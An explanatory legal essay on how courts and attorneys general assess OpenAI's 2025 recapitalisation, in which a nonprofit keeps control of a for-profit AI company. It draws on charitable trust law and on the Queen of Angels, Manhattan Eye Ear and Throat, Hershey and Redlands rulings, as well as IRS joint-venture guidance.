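# How courts and attorneys general judge a restructuring in which a nonprofit keeps control of a for-profit AI company

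## What the law requires when a charity controls a company

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is a business controlled by a charity. Its founders set up the charity, OpenAI, Inc., in Delaware in 2015. It is now called the OpenAI Foundation, and all sides of the argument call it the nonprofit. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most economically valuable work better than people, benefits all of humanity. The staff, research and products are in a for-profit company that the nonprofit controls. In October 2025, in a step known as the recapitalisation, the nonprofit and the company's investors exchanged their interests in that company for ordinary shares in a new corporation. The nonprofit kept the power to choose the new corporation's directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, the states' chief law officers, reviewed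 the exchange and chose not to object. No court has yet ruled on whether the restructuring breached the mission.

A charity may lawfully own a business, and many do. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from the company's lawyers to California's attorney general, cites the Mozilla Foundation, which owns the for-profit corporation behind the Firefox browser. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* compares OpenAI with the Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark and notes that such structures are more common in Europe. Charities usually use them to raise capital, because a charity has no shares to sell but its subsidiary can take investors' money and pay them a return.

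Investors may keep the return on their own money, but the charity's property (its cash, its patents, its stake in the company) must stay devoted to its purpose. Federal tax law reinforces this requirement. *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) explains that a Delaware charity's founding document must provide that, if the charity dissolves, its remaining assets go to another charity or to a government for public use. The ban on private gain does not stop a charity from paying people. OpenAI's lawyers argued that giving employees financial interests served the mission, because the nonprofit could not otherwise attract the people it needed. They were responding to a petition from nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations, who saw the same payments as a diversion of charitable assets to private gain.

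### Charitable corporations and charitable trusts

A charitable corporation has no owners, and its founding document, the certificate or articles of incorporation, commits it to a charitable purpose. The corporation owns its property outright and a board of directors runs it, but the board may not spend however it likes. Aprill and colleagues cite a 1963 Delaware decision, *Denckla v. Independence Foundation*, under which a corporation that receives an unrestricted gift may not divert it from the charitable purposes in its certificate.

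A charitable trust is property that its holder is legally bound to use for a charitable purpose. The person whose gift creates the trust is the settlor. California courts look for the settlor's intention to create a trust, identifiable property, and a charitable purpose. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers restated that test in January 2026 in a suit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor (*Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, FindLaw).

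A charitable corporation can hold some of its money in trust, depending on how the donor gave it. Someone who gives to a research hospital without conditions makes a general gift, which the hospital may spend on nurses or heating. Someone who gives "to support medical research" creates a trust, even though the hospital already does research. A general gift is protected only by the charity's certificate of incorporation, which the board can amend by the proper procedure, but the board cannot change a donor's specific terms by itself. Musk said he gave roughly $38 million on the condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and stay open source; OpenAI said he gave to its general purposes.

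California officials also use "trust" more loosely. In December 2024 a deputy attorney general wrote to OpenAI that its articles made its assets "irrevocably dedicated to its charitable purpose", and cited his office's duty to protect assets held in charitable trust, according to The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company*. He meant everything the nonprofit owned. An accusation that OpenAI breached a charitable trust can therefore concern either one donor's conditions or all the charity's property, and the two require different evidence.

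### Purpose, control and value

Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings wanted to ensure in her review that the mission kept priority over profit, that the nonprofit kept control, and that the nonprofit got fair treatment in the exchange, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Most disputes over restructured charities are about some mixture of these concerns.

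To find the purpose, a court starts with the certificate. According to Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter from law professors, AI researchers, nonprofit groups and former OpenAI employees, judges in Delaware and California read a certificate much as they read a contract. Delaware judges rely on the plain meaning unless the words are ambiguous. California judges will also consider outside evidence, such as founders' emails, if it supports a meaning the words could reasonably have. This matters for OpenAI because its certificate has changed. The 2015 version referred to research, development and distribution of AI technology, which the nonprofit would seek to open source "when applicable". The sentence about AGI and all of humanity appears in an amended version filed in April 2020. OpenAI's lawyers read that very broad sentence as a reason to stay at the front of the field and raise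 whatever that costs. The letter's signatories hold that building AGI is only one means to the mission and must give way when the two conflict.

Formal control consists of votes, vetoes and powers of appointment. In a 2004 ruling described by Aprill and colleagues, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) considered more than the number of votes. A university and a video-training firm had formed a company to train teachers. Each owned half and picked three of the six directors, so the university had no majority. But the university alone could approve the curriculum, materials, instructors and standard for passing, and the IRS accepted that the venture served its educational purpose. The ruling applies imperfectly to a charity that has put nearly all its work into a company, because it concerned tax exemption and the venture was a small part of what the university did.

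Control in fact is harder to establish, because a judge needs testimony as well as the certificate to find out whether directors feel free to use their power. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board used its undoubted power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, then reinstated him after almost the entire staff threatened to leave. Aprill and colleagues concluded that Altman, not the board, seemed to be in charge. OpenAI's lawyers answered that the nonprofit came out of the episode stronger, with more independent directors and a stricter conflict-of-interest policy.

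The company's legal form also matters. OpenAI's is now a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit corporation whose directors must, under section 362(a) of Delaware's corporation law, balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and a stated public benefit. (In California, the same phrase means a type of nonprofit.) Balancing these interests is a weaker duty than putting the mission first. Not for Private Gain adds that stockholders can sue over the balance but the intended beneficiaries cannot. The PBC form alone therefore does little to bind a company to a mission. That requires the nonprofit's control or extra terms, such as the October 2025 condition that directors consider only the mission on safety questions.

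A charity that hands over an asset should get what the asset is worth, and boards usually hire an independent valuer to show that it did. OpenAI's lawyers say the nonprofit received a stake equal to the fair market value of the assets it transferred to its new company in 2019. According to Gonzalez Rogers's order, on FindLaw, the nonprofit moved "substantially all" of its intellectual property and all of its employees. Control also has monetary value. The Markup cites Blue Cross of California, which gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations after moving assets into a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen estimated in October 2024 that control of OpenAI was worth at least $30 billion.

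*Not for Private Gain* argues that no price would compensate the charity for giving up control. It compares the case to a nonprofit for safe nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other charitable work. The comparison is partisan, but it shows that a court must decide what the charity is for before it can decide what counts as fair compensation. Money can replace control if the charity's purpose is to fund public benefits, but probably nothing the charity could buy would replace it if the purpose is to steer how AGI arrives.

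### How far judges defer to directors

A fiduciary duty is the legal duty of a director or trustee to act with care and loyalty for someone else or for a purpose. Directors of an ordinary corporation owe this duty to the corporation and its stockholders, while a charity's directors owe it to the charity in light of its purposes.

Judges seldom second-guess directors' decisions. Under the business judgment rule, they presume that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that the decision served the corporation. A plaintiff who cannot rebut that presumption normally loses, even if the decision turned out badly. Judges defer because directors know the organisation better than they do, and because reasonable risks can look foolish in hindsight. The deference ends if the directors who approved a deal stood to gain from it, did not inform themselves, or acted in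 bad faith. If they had a conflict of interest, a Delaware judge may make them prove that both the price and the process were fair.

In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the Delaware Supreme Court recognized a further limit on charities when it held that those who control a charitable corporation "have a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". Not for Private Gain argues from Delaware case law that any transaction clearly threatening the charity's purpose or assets is invalid even if directors with no personal stake approved it, because the corporation had no power to make it. So directors have wide latitude in how they pursue the charity's purpose but very little to change it. A board with a mission as broad as OpenAI's will describe giving up some control to raise capital as a way to pursue that mission, and a judge would have to decide whether it is.

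When a charitable purpose can no longer be carried out, as when the disease a fund was meant to fight has disappeared, a court may redirect the property to a similar charitable purpose under a doctrine called cy pres (law French for "as near as possible"). Traditionally, the original purpose must have become impossible, impracticable or unlawful; a board's preference for a different cause is not enough. The doctrine developed around trusts, whereas a charitable corporation's board can usually change the corporation's purposes for the future by amending its certificate, typically with notice to the state. Aprill and colleagues write that whether property the corporation already holds must stay with the old purpose depends on the state and on any restrictions attached to the property, though some Delaware case law ties even a charity's general assets to that charity's own purposes. OpenAI (2024)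 avoided the issue by presenting its restructuring as a new way to pursue the same mission. Critics replied that the nonprofit's planned grants for health care, education and science amounted to a different mission.

### Who may sue, when, and in which state

A charity has no owners, and its beneficiaries are often too numerous or too loosely defined to go to court, so the attorney general acts for them. In Delaware, the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of every nonprofit, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. An attorney general can investigate, negotiate conditions and sue. Deciding not to object to a deal does not mean the attorney general has judged it lawful. In his *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, California Attorney General Rob Bonta expressly reserved all his rights. Aprill and colleagues doubted in 2024 that state regulators, with their depleted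 budgets, could supervise OpenAI effectively.

Anyone else needs standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim to court. Judges grant it sparingly, partly to protect charities from harassment by strangers. A fellow trustee has standing, as does a person with a "special interest" in the trust. Whether donors have it is contested. The second *Restatement of Trusts* (1959), a summary of the law that judges often follow, excluded the settlor, the person who creates the trust, but the third includes the settlor. In Delaware, only a charity's members may sue on its behalf, although in practice the members and the directors are often the same people.

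A plaintiff with standing can still sue too late. The statute of limitations sets a filing deadline, which runs from when the wrong occurred or when the plaintiff discovered it or should have discovered it. California allows three years for fraud and two for a claim on an implied contract. Musk made his last payment in September 2020 and sued in August 2024. A jury rejected his suit in May 2026 (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026), and there was no ruling on whether the restructuring breached the mission.

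Two states oversee the nonprofit because it is a Delaware corporation that keeps its assets and does most of its work in California. By long-standing convention, the state of incorporation governs a corporation's internal affairs, such as who sits on the board and what duties directors owe. California's charity supervision statute covers out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets there, and Gonzalez Rogers held, over OpenAI's objection, that California law on who may sue applied to the company for much the same reason. Even so, the California memorandum defines the directors' duties by Delaware law. The IRS has a smaller role. It can police whether the nonprofit serves a valid charitable purpose, but it is largely indifferent to which one.

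### OpenAI's structures, 2015 to 2025

- 2015: The founders incorporated the nonprofit in Delaware as a research charity that lived on donations and had no commercial revenue.
- 2019: The nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary under its own control, the capped-profit company, whose investors and employees could earn only up to a fixed limit.
- December 2024: OpenAI proposed to turn that company into a PBC that would run the business itself, leaving the nonprofit with shares and a programme of charitable work.
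- May 2025: After talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the PBC and that ordinary stock would replace the capped profits.
- October 2025: The recapitalisation closed, and the nonprofit received, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, 26 per cent of the PBC, a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, and the sole power to appoint and replace the PBC's directors.

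## Three earlier rulings on charities that sold or repurposed their main asset

Judges have seldom ruled on a charity that wants to change the terms on which it owns a large business. In the three nearest cases, the state's attorney general objected and the charity lost. A California charity leased out its hospital and planned to spend the rent on clinics. A New York charity wanted to sell its hospital buildings and do much the same with the proceeds. A Pennsylvania trust tried to sell its voting control of Hershey, the chocolate company. None of these boards proposed keeping control of a business while changing how investors and the nonprofit share in its value, which is what OpenAI's board did in October 2025. The cases are mainly useful for showing what a judge would examine and how closely.

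### Queen of Angels: a hospital that became a landlord

The Franciscan Sisters of the Sacred Heart, a Catholic order based in Illinois, ran the Queen of Angels Hospital in Los Angeles through a nonprofit corporation formed in 1927. In April 1971, with the hospital in financial difficulty, the corporation's board approved a lease to W.D.C. Services, a firm of hospital entrepreneurs. The lease ran for 25 years, with options to extend it to 45, at a minimum rent of $800,000 a year for the first two years and $1 million a year after that. The board kept an outpatient clinic and a convent house, and planned to spend much of the rent on new clinics in east and south central Los Angeles that would treat poor people for free.

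The charity asked a court to declare the lease valid, and the trial judge did so over the attorney general's objection. A unanimous appeals panel reversed that decision in 1977 in *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger*, with Presiding Justice Kaus writing the opinion. He started from the California Supreme Court's rule that everything a solely charitable corporation owns is held in charitable trust for the purposes declared in its articles, even if donors attached no conditions. A California official used "trust" in this broad sense when referring to OpenAI's assets in 2024.

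The dispute was therefore about the charity's purpose, and both sides agreed that a court should look at the articles and at how the charity had behaved. The purposes listed in the articles covered running a hospital in Los Angeles, acts of Christian charity "particularly among the sick and ailing", and educating nurses and medical students. The charity's lawyers argued that free clinics easily fitted this list. Kaus agreed that they fitted, but thought this did not settle the case.

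Kaus went through the articles clause by clause. The corporation's name described a hospital. The clause on medical treatment began and ended with operating a hospital. The clause on Christian charity ended with housing and caring for sick people, which also suggested a hospital, and the clause on education seemed to refer back to the hospital. Kaus gave most weight to the clause on revenue, which required income from the hospital to go towards improving it or widening the charity's other work. That made sense only if the hospital kept operating. The articles did not mention clinics. A catch-all clause permitted anything "useful or advantageous", but Kaus read it in the light of the specific clauses before it.

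The charity's conduct supported the same conclusion. It had run a hospital continuously from 1927 to 1971, and its clinic was inside the hospital and used the hospital's resources. It had told the state tax board that its business was running a hospital, made similar statements to the Internal Revenue Service, and raised money from the public on that basis. Kaus held that these acts further bound the charity to its primary purpose, and that it could add clinics to the hospital but not replace the hospital with them.

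Kaus was willing to assume that the clinics were a good cause, which nobody denied. He relied on an earlier case, *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons*, in which the trustees of a college of osteopathy had decided to turn it into a conventional medical school. The California Supreme Court held that the plan, if proved as alleged, would breach the college's charitable trust, even though conventional medicine was no worse a use of charitable money. The test is whether the articles authorise the new purpose, even if that purpose is as good as the old one or better. Queen of Angels' articles named other hospitals to receive its assets if it gave up its work. Kaus wrote that "it cannot do both", meaning that the board could keep the assets only if it ran a hospital, and had to hand them over if it stopped.

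This ruling partly helps a board that keeps control of its business. Kaus had no objection to a charity using its main asset to pay for other things, as long as its main purpose continued. But keeping ownership of the building did not help the Queen of Angels board, because the charity would no longer have been running a hospital. By that reasoning, OpenAI's nonprofit needs not only to keep voting control of the company but also to use that control to pursue the mission.

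The comparison is weakest on the charity's purpose. A judge can easily tell whether a charity is running a hospital in Los Angeles, but OpenAI's purpose, ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, is a result that a board could claim to pursue by doing research, controlling a company or perhaps making grants. OpenAI's defenders can therefore say that the recapitalisation did not abandon that purpose. A critic would use the other half of Kaus's method and cite what OpenAI told donors and tax authorities in its early years to show that the broad words had a narrower meaning.

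OpenAI amended its certificate in 2020, so a critic might also ask which version counts. Consumer Reports' *Keeping the Trust* (2013) describes another hospital ruling, in which a court held that a corporation taking over a nonprofit hospital must honour the articles that governed the hospital throughout its history, and cannot avoid this by amending them. If a court took that view of OpenAI, money and patents the nonprofit acquired before 2020 might still be restricted to the purposes in its 2015 certificate.

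The same case involved two smaller disputes over payments to insiders. In June 1971 the order billed the hospital $16 million for the sisters' past services. The board settled by promising $200 a month to every sister over 70 and to as many as ten long-serving lay workers. For the 129 sisters then eligible, this came to $309,600 a year. The hospital had already paid the order whatever it asked for over the years, and the pension covered sisters who had never worked there. Both courts held the promise invalid. The second dispute concerned J. J. Brandlin, the lawyer who negotiated the lease, who also sat on the charity's board. He was to share a fee of 3 per cent of the rent for five years and 2 per cent afterwards. Kaus called this mixture of roles "legal and professional dynamite" but let the fee stand, because Brandlin had done real work for it and appeared to have followed the rules on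 disclosure and stepping aside.

The difference seems to be that the charity got something in return for the fee and nothing for the pension. The same distinction matters when a board changes the economics of a business it still controls. Shares for investors who put in capital, or for employees who do the work, are like the fee, but lifting a limit on investors' profits would be like the pension if the nonprofit received nothing of similar value.

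California charities could still sell hospitals after the ruling. In 1998 the attorney general, Dan Lungren, approved the sale of the merged successor, Queen of Angels-Hollywood Presbyterian, to the for-profit chain Tenet for $86.4 million (Los Angeles Times, *Lungren OKs Sale of Queen of Angels Hospital*). Consumer advocates and the Catholic Church objected. State law required the proceeds and the hospital's existing assets ($272 million) to go to a foundation for community health care. The plan OpenAI announced in December 2024 and later dropped was similar, although a health foundation stays closer to a community hospital's purpose than a grant-making foundation might to OpenAI's mission.

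### Manhattan Eye, Ear and Throat: the price and the process

Directors of a New York charity need outside approval to sell its main asset. In 1999 a charity needed a court's approval to dispose of substantially all its assets, because it had no shareholders who could vote the deal down. Since July 2014 charities have been able to seek the attorney general's approval instead. Section 511 of the state's nonprofit law, printed in the New York State Senate's *Petition for court approval* (2014), sets out how a charity asks a court for approval to sell, lease, exchange or otherwise dispose of those assets. The attorney general is automatically a party to the court proceeding.

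The judge must be satisfied that the price and terms are fair and reasonable to the charity, and that the deal will promote the charity's purposes. The judge assesses fairness on the facts when the charity signed the contract, but assesses the effect on its purposes on the facts when the case reaches court. Before 1972, judges used a narrower test of fairness, which was fair market value. Before 1969, the statute used the looser term "interests" rather than "purposes".

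In 1999 the Manhattan Eye, Ear and Throat Hospital, a leading teaching hospital founded in 1869, sought approval to sell its three buildings on East 64th Street for $41 million. Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre, would take one building, and a developer would build flats on the rest of the site. The charity would close the hospital, stop training specialists, and use most of the money for walk-in diagnostic and treatment centres in poorer parts of the city. In *Manhattan Eye, Ear & Throat Hosp. v. Spitzer* (1999), Judge Bernard Fried heard thirteen days of evidence and refused approval on both grounds.

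He had almost no precedent for a deal of this size, so he borrowed a list of factors from a Nebraska statute on hospital conversions. They include whether the board took proper care in deciding to sell and in choosing a buyer, whether it used suitable experts, whether directors and experts disclosed their conflicts of interest, and whether the charity would get reasonably fair value. Most of his opinion is a history of how the board decided.

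In October 1998 most of the medical staff wrote to the board about what they called a crisis at the hospital. The board's president, Lindsay Herkness, told one of the doctors that if they gave him a hard time he would sell the hospital. In January 1999 Sloan Kettering made an unexpected offer, and by 22 February the board had voted to sell the buildings. Its financial adviser, Shattuck Hammond, was to receive $100,000 plus 1 per cent of the value of any transaction that closed. At least two directors did not know that the 1 per cent depended on closing. The adviser told the board that the hospital had no value as a business and that only the land was worth anything. Fried declined to find that the fee had distorted the advice, but he held that the board could not be confident the advice was disinterested.

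The appraisers had valued the property at $46 million to $55 million and expected a sale to take about a year. In May, with five directors present, the board took a break from its meeting while the adviser telephoned a rival bidder, then accepted the $41 million offer. A $44 million bid from another party was open at the time.

Two hospital groups wanted to keep the hospital open rather than buy its buildings. Continuum Health Partners offered to cover the hospital's losses for five years and invest up to $15 million, on condition that the existing directors resigned. Lenox Hill Hospital offered at least $3 million a year for ten years, and would have put two of the buildings into a foundation run by the existing board. The adviser gave the directors incomplete or wrong accounts of both offers. He also refused to attend a meeting with Continuum when he learned that the attorney general's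 staff would be there. Fried concluded that the board had "confused preservation of the Hospital with preservation of the Board".

Fried accepted that $41 million might be a fair price for the land. But these offers showed that other institutions were ready to spend large sums to run the hospital, so the working hospital and its name also had value. The price could not be fair because the board had left both out.

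The charity argued that the purpose stated in its certificate already covered the treatment centres, because New York's health law defines "hospital" to include them. Fried called this sophistry. The directors had approved an amendment to the certificate to allow for the centres, although they never filed it, and he took their approval as evidence that they knew they were changing the mission. They had commissioned no study of the centres before deciding to sell. They hired consultants only when the state health department asked for a business plan, and did so to support a plan they had already chosen.

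Fried condemned these decisions because of their order. A board may have to give up a mission it can no longer afford, but it must establish that before it looks for a sale. This board saw what the land was worth, decided to sell, and then found a new mission to justify the sale. Fried linked the required order to the "duty of obedience", a director's duty to stay faithful to the charity's stated purposes. He wrote that turning away from the central mission should be "a carefully chosen option of last resort".

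The standard of review mattered a great deal. In May 1999 the hospital's surgeons had sued to stop the same sale. Fried dismissed their case for lack of standing and added that he could not have found the board's decision irrational, in bad faith or outside the business judgment rule. Judge Fried (2006) recalled that decision in *64th Assoc., L.L.C. v Manhattan Eye, Ear, & Throat Hosp*, which concerned a later dispute over the contract. His view changed between May and December partly because the evidence was better and partly because he had a different question to answer. In May he asked whether the board had acted within its discretion, while in December the board had to persuade him that the deal was fair and served the mission.

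After the refusal, the board accepted Lenox Hill's proposal, Fried approved it in February 2000, and the hospital stayed open on the same site. The rejected developer then claimed its expenses under a clause that required the charity to reimburse the two buyers up to $1.6 million if approval failed. In 2004 New York's highest court held that such a clause must meet the same test as the sale itself, and in 2006 Fried struck it down. He found that nobody had told the board about the clause and that a charity in such poor financial shape could not afford it. A court applying this test can therefore examine individual terms of a restructuring as well as the price. The test is still in use, as in a case before Judge Goetz (2024) in which a podiatry college sought approval to transfer its assets to Touro University.

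If a judge reviewed OpenAI's recapitalisation in this way, the nonprofit's continued control would help the company on the question of charitable purpose but would not settle whether the deal was fair. New York's statute covers exchanges, and the nonprofit exchanged its interests for shares. A judge would ask whether the valuers had counted everything the nonprofit gave up, including its claim on profits above the investors' limit, a question that belongs to the attorneys general's 2025 reviews. The judge would also ask whether the board had looked for ways to raise money on the old terms, whether its advisers were paid only if the deal closed, and whether the directors had decided what the mission needed before they decided what investors would get.

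OpenAI did not have to satisfy a judge on any of this. The New York statute does not apply to a Delaware corporation. Anyone who challenges the recapitalisation in court would probably face questions of standing and the business judgment rule first, as the surgeons did. The facts are also more favourable to OpenAI's board, which did not close the business or sell it to someone else. Fried's ruling is better evidence of what a demanding review would involve than of how a Delaware judge would decide.

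### Hershey: selling control of a company

The Hershey case is closest to OpenAI in structure. In 1909 Milton Hershey, the chocolate manufacturer, and his wife Catherine set up a trust to endow a school for orphans in the Pennsylvania town he was building around his factory. In 1918 he gave it most of his fortune, including the controlling shares in his company. By 2002 the trust held 31 per cent of the common stock but 77 per cent of the votes, according to Fox News' *Trustees Contest Court Order Blocking Sale of Hershey Foods*. OpenAI's nonprofit likewise holds a minority of the shares but can choose the directors.

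On 25 July 2002 the trustees announced that they had asked the company to seek bids. The only reason they gave was to diversify, since more than 58 per cent of the trust's assets were in the company's stock. The share price rose from $62.50 to $78.30 on the news. The gum maker Wrigley made a bid, and Nestlé and Cadbury Schweppes together offered about $10.2 billion, according to Convenience Store News' *Judge Blasts Hershey Trust Board*.

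Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, was running for governor. He asked the county orphans' court, which supervises trusts, to require its approval for any sale and to forbid the trustees from committing to one in the meantime. Judge Warren Morgan granted the temporary ban on 4 September. Two weeks later, President Judge Colins upheld it for the Commonwealth Court, a state appeals court, in *In Re Milton Hershey School Trust* (2002) and attached Morgan's opinion.

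A preliminary injunction preserves the existing situation until a court can decide the case. The party seeking one must show that it will prevent immediate harm that money could not repair, that refusing it would do more damage than granting it, that it restores the situation that existed before the dispute, that it is suited to stopping an evident wrong, and that the party's legal right is clear. Morgan relaxed the last requirement, holding it enough that the attorney general had raised "substantial legal questions". Colins then asked only whether Morgan had apparently reasonable grounds for her decision. He expressly left aside the trustees' main argument, that an attorney general has no power to stop an otherwise lawful sale to protect the public.

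Much of Morgan's reasoning was about the sale's effect on the town. A former chief executive of Hershey had testified that a buyer would probably cut jobs and close duplicate plants. Morgan held that the attorney general could ask whether a trustee's act harmed the public even if the trust deed permitted the act, because a charity also benefits people other than its named beneficiaries. A short delay would do little harm, but a completed sale could not be undone.

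He also doubted that the sale served the trust. The deed gave the trustees wide discretion over investments, but Hershey had kept the controlling shares as almost the sole asset from 1918 until he died in 1945, and had put local people in charge of both the school and the company's stock. Pennsylvania law did not require a trust that old to diversify. The school also did not need the money. In 1999 its managers had told Morgan that the trust's accumulated income, about $750 million, was more than the school could ever use, and had asked him to apply cy pres so that they could spend part of it on an institute to study the problems of needy children. He refused because the founders had not intended such an institute.

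One passage in Morgan's opinion applies almost directly to OpenAI. He noted that nobody had proposed selling only enough shares to leave the trust in control, or explained why such a sale would not meet any need for funds. He then asked whether a high price today was "a reasonable trade-off for permanently retaining" control. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's restructuring, in which the nonprofit kept control and accepted new financial terms, is roughly the alternative he had in mind. The December 2024 version, in which the nonprofit would have given up control for shares, would have raised his question directly.

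Judge Pellegrini dissented in *In Re Milton Hershey School Trust*. He argued that an attorney general may enforce the terms a founder laid down but is not a co-trustee and may not pursue other public goals through a trust. He read the older cases Morgan cited as protecting the people a trust was meant to benefit, here the schoolchildren, not the public at large. The deed gave the trustee and the school's managers sole authority over investments. He also thought the challenge was premature, because no one could know what harm an agreement would do until there was one. The order forbade even an "understanding", which stopped the trustees from negotiating a deal they could bring to court.

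The appeals court had told Morgan to decide the merits within 30 days, but the trustees abandoned the sale first, so no court decided whether they had the right to sell. In October Morgan lifted the injunction as moot, described the trustees as "distant and disconnected from the charitable interests they serve", and ordered them to notify the attorney general promptly if they ever again intended to sell control.

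The main criticism is that protecting the town cost the children's trust money. *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, by the law professors Klick and Sitkoff (2008), estimates that, after adjusting for market movements, news of the sale raised Hershey's value by more than 25 per cent and news of its cancellation lowered it by nearly 12 per cent. The paper puts the loss to all shareholders at about $2.7 billion. The trust's share was about $850 million, which was roughly 15 per cent of its value in 2002 and about $62,000 for each of the company's workers. The paper also suggests that when an elected attorney general does intervene, he may do so for political reasons. When the food company Mondelez bid for Hershey in 2016, an opinion article in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, *Charity and Children Suffer as Hershey’s Board Fends Off Lucrative Merger Bid* (2016), made a similar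 complaint, pointing out that the endowment had grown by $12 billion since 1970 while the school had added only 400 pupils.

This is a strong criticism of the ruling on jobs. The deed was for a school, and Morgan cited no case in which a court had made trustees give up money for the sake of a neighbouring workforce. Some politicians evidently thought the law needed changing. The Herald-Standard's *Judge issues temporary restraining order against Hershey sale* describes a proposal to let trustees consider a community's interests before selling control of a company. An attorney general reviewing OpenAI could make the same mistake by bargaining for something that is useful to the state but has little to do with the nonprofit's mission.

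The financial estimate applies less well to OpenAI. Klick and Sitkoff studied one company over one summer and warned against generalising too far. More importantly, they could measure the loss in dollars because the trust existed to fund a school. They also counted it as a defect that the trust's control made Hershey's managers cautious. After the Second World War, for example, the company rationed its chocolate and stockpiled cocoa when it could have expanded, because its head feared for the children's income. OpenAI's critics, however, want the nonprofit's control to make decisions about safety more cautious.

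Their study also gives a reason not to rely too heavily on the nonprofit's votes. The Hershey trustees held 77 per cent of the votes for decades, but the jump in the share price suggests that they had not used them to make the company perform. They had little personal reason to, and nobody was watching them closely. A nonprofit could likewise fail to use its votes to protect its mission, and the later hospital joint-venture cases depend on whether a charity's formal rights gave it control in fact.

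The two charities also differ in legal form. Hershey's school had a trust with a deed and a trustee, while OpenAI's nonprofit is a corporation with a board. *Parens Patriae, The Business Judgment Rule and Not-for-profit Corporations*, by Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney, the law firm that had represented the Hershey trustees, explains that a trustee must follow the trust document strictly, whereas the law allows and requires a nonprofit's directors to use business judgment. That would give OpenAI's directors more discretion than Hershey's trustees had. The difference is smaller than it looks, though, because the rules for supervising charitable corporations grew out of trust law, as Klick and Sitkoff note, and courts ordinarily apply many of the same principles to both.

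## Two hospital cases on whether a nonprofit really controls a joint venture

The Hershey trustees seem to have made little use of their voting control. American courts have looked most closely at this difference between voting rights and real control in tax cases about health care. In the 1990s, some nonprofit hospitals short of money formed joint ventures with for-profit chains, and the IRS had to decide whether those nonprofits were still charities.

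Under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, a charity is exempt from federal income tax only if it operates "exclusively" for charitable purposes. Under the regulations, "exclusively" means "primarily", but a substantial non-charitable purpose ends the exemption, however much good the organisation also does. A partnership pays no income tax, so the IRS and the courts treat its activities as the partners' activities. If a charity has put its whole hospital into a partnership, its exemption therefore depends on the partnership's purpose.

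### The tax authority's two examples

A revenue ruling is the IRS's published opinion on how the law applies to a set of facts. Judges give it weight but need not follow it. *Rev. Rul. 98-15* (1998) compares two invented charities. Each puts its hospital and all its other operating assets into a new company formed with a for-profit chain, and receives ownership in proportion to its contribution. Each plans to spend its share of the profits on health grants. A management company runs each hospital day to day for a fee based on gross revenue. The IRS concludes that only one of the charities keeps its tax exemption.

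| | Keeps its exemption | Loses its exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Board | Charity picks three of five members | Each side picks three of six |
| Purpose in the governing documents | Duty to promote the community's health overrides any duty to make money for the owners | Owning and running health care facilities, with no charitable duty |
| Matters reserved to the board | Budgets, executives, contracts above a set sum, changes in services, sales of facilities, the management contract | Budgets, executives, "unusually large" contracts, profit distributions above a minimum |
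| Manager | Unrelated to either owner; renewal by mutual consent | The chain's subsidiary, which can renew its own contract |
| Top executives | Chosen by the board | Charity agrees in advance to approve two people who had worked for the chain |

For the second charity, the IRS reasoned that the hospital could turn poor patients away because it had no binding duty to serve the community. It also noted that the charity could not start a new health programme unless at least one of the chain's appointees voted for it. The charity's directors would get most of their information from executives who came from the chain, and the manager could sign ordinary contracts without asking the board. The planned grants did not save the charity's exemption, because the IRS considered how its main activity would be run as well as where the money went.

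For-profit chains disliked the model the ruling approved. California Healthline's *Hospital Joint Ventures* reported soon afterwards that nobody had found an existing whole-hospital venture that complied with the ruling, and that observers doubted most companies would accept less than an equal share of control. Several ventures had already collapsed. The ruling also left unclear which differences between its two examples mattered most and what would happen if a charity had only some of the protections.

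### Redlands: a veto without the power to act

Redlands Health Systems, the nonprofit parent of a community hospital in California, wanted more capacity for outpatient surgery but lacked the capital and the experience to build a separate centre. In 1990 it formed a partnership with a subsidiary of Surgical Care Affiliates (SCA), a listed company that ran surgery centres nationwide. The partnership bought 61 per cent of an existing for-profit centre two blocks from the hospital. The nonprofit supplied about 37 per cent of the partnership's capital, or $1.1 million, and borrowed most of that from SCA. It then moved its stake into a new nonprofit, Redlands Surgical Services, which had no paid staff and no other activity.

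In *Redlands Surgical Services v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (1999), Judge Thornton of the U.S. Tax Court upheld the IRS's refusal to recognise the new nonprofit as a charity. The nonprofit had argued that control did not matter and that he should look at what the surgery centre did. Thornton replied that the centre's profits went to private investors as well as to the nonprofit, and that nobody could separate the charitable part of the business from the rest. On the nonprofit's argument, a charity could get all its income from a passive stake in an ordinary medical business. He treated the contracts the nonprofit had signed as evidence of its own purposes. If the nonprofit handed its only activity to partners who had no duty to put charity first, it "cannot be assured" that the activity would serve charity.

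The partnership agreement contained no such duty. Its preamble mentioned affordable care, but only as something the nonprofit wanted. The surgery centre's own agreement could be changed to comply with the law, but only if the changes did not materially reduce the investors' returns.

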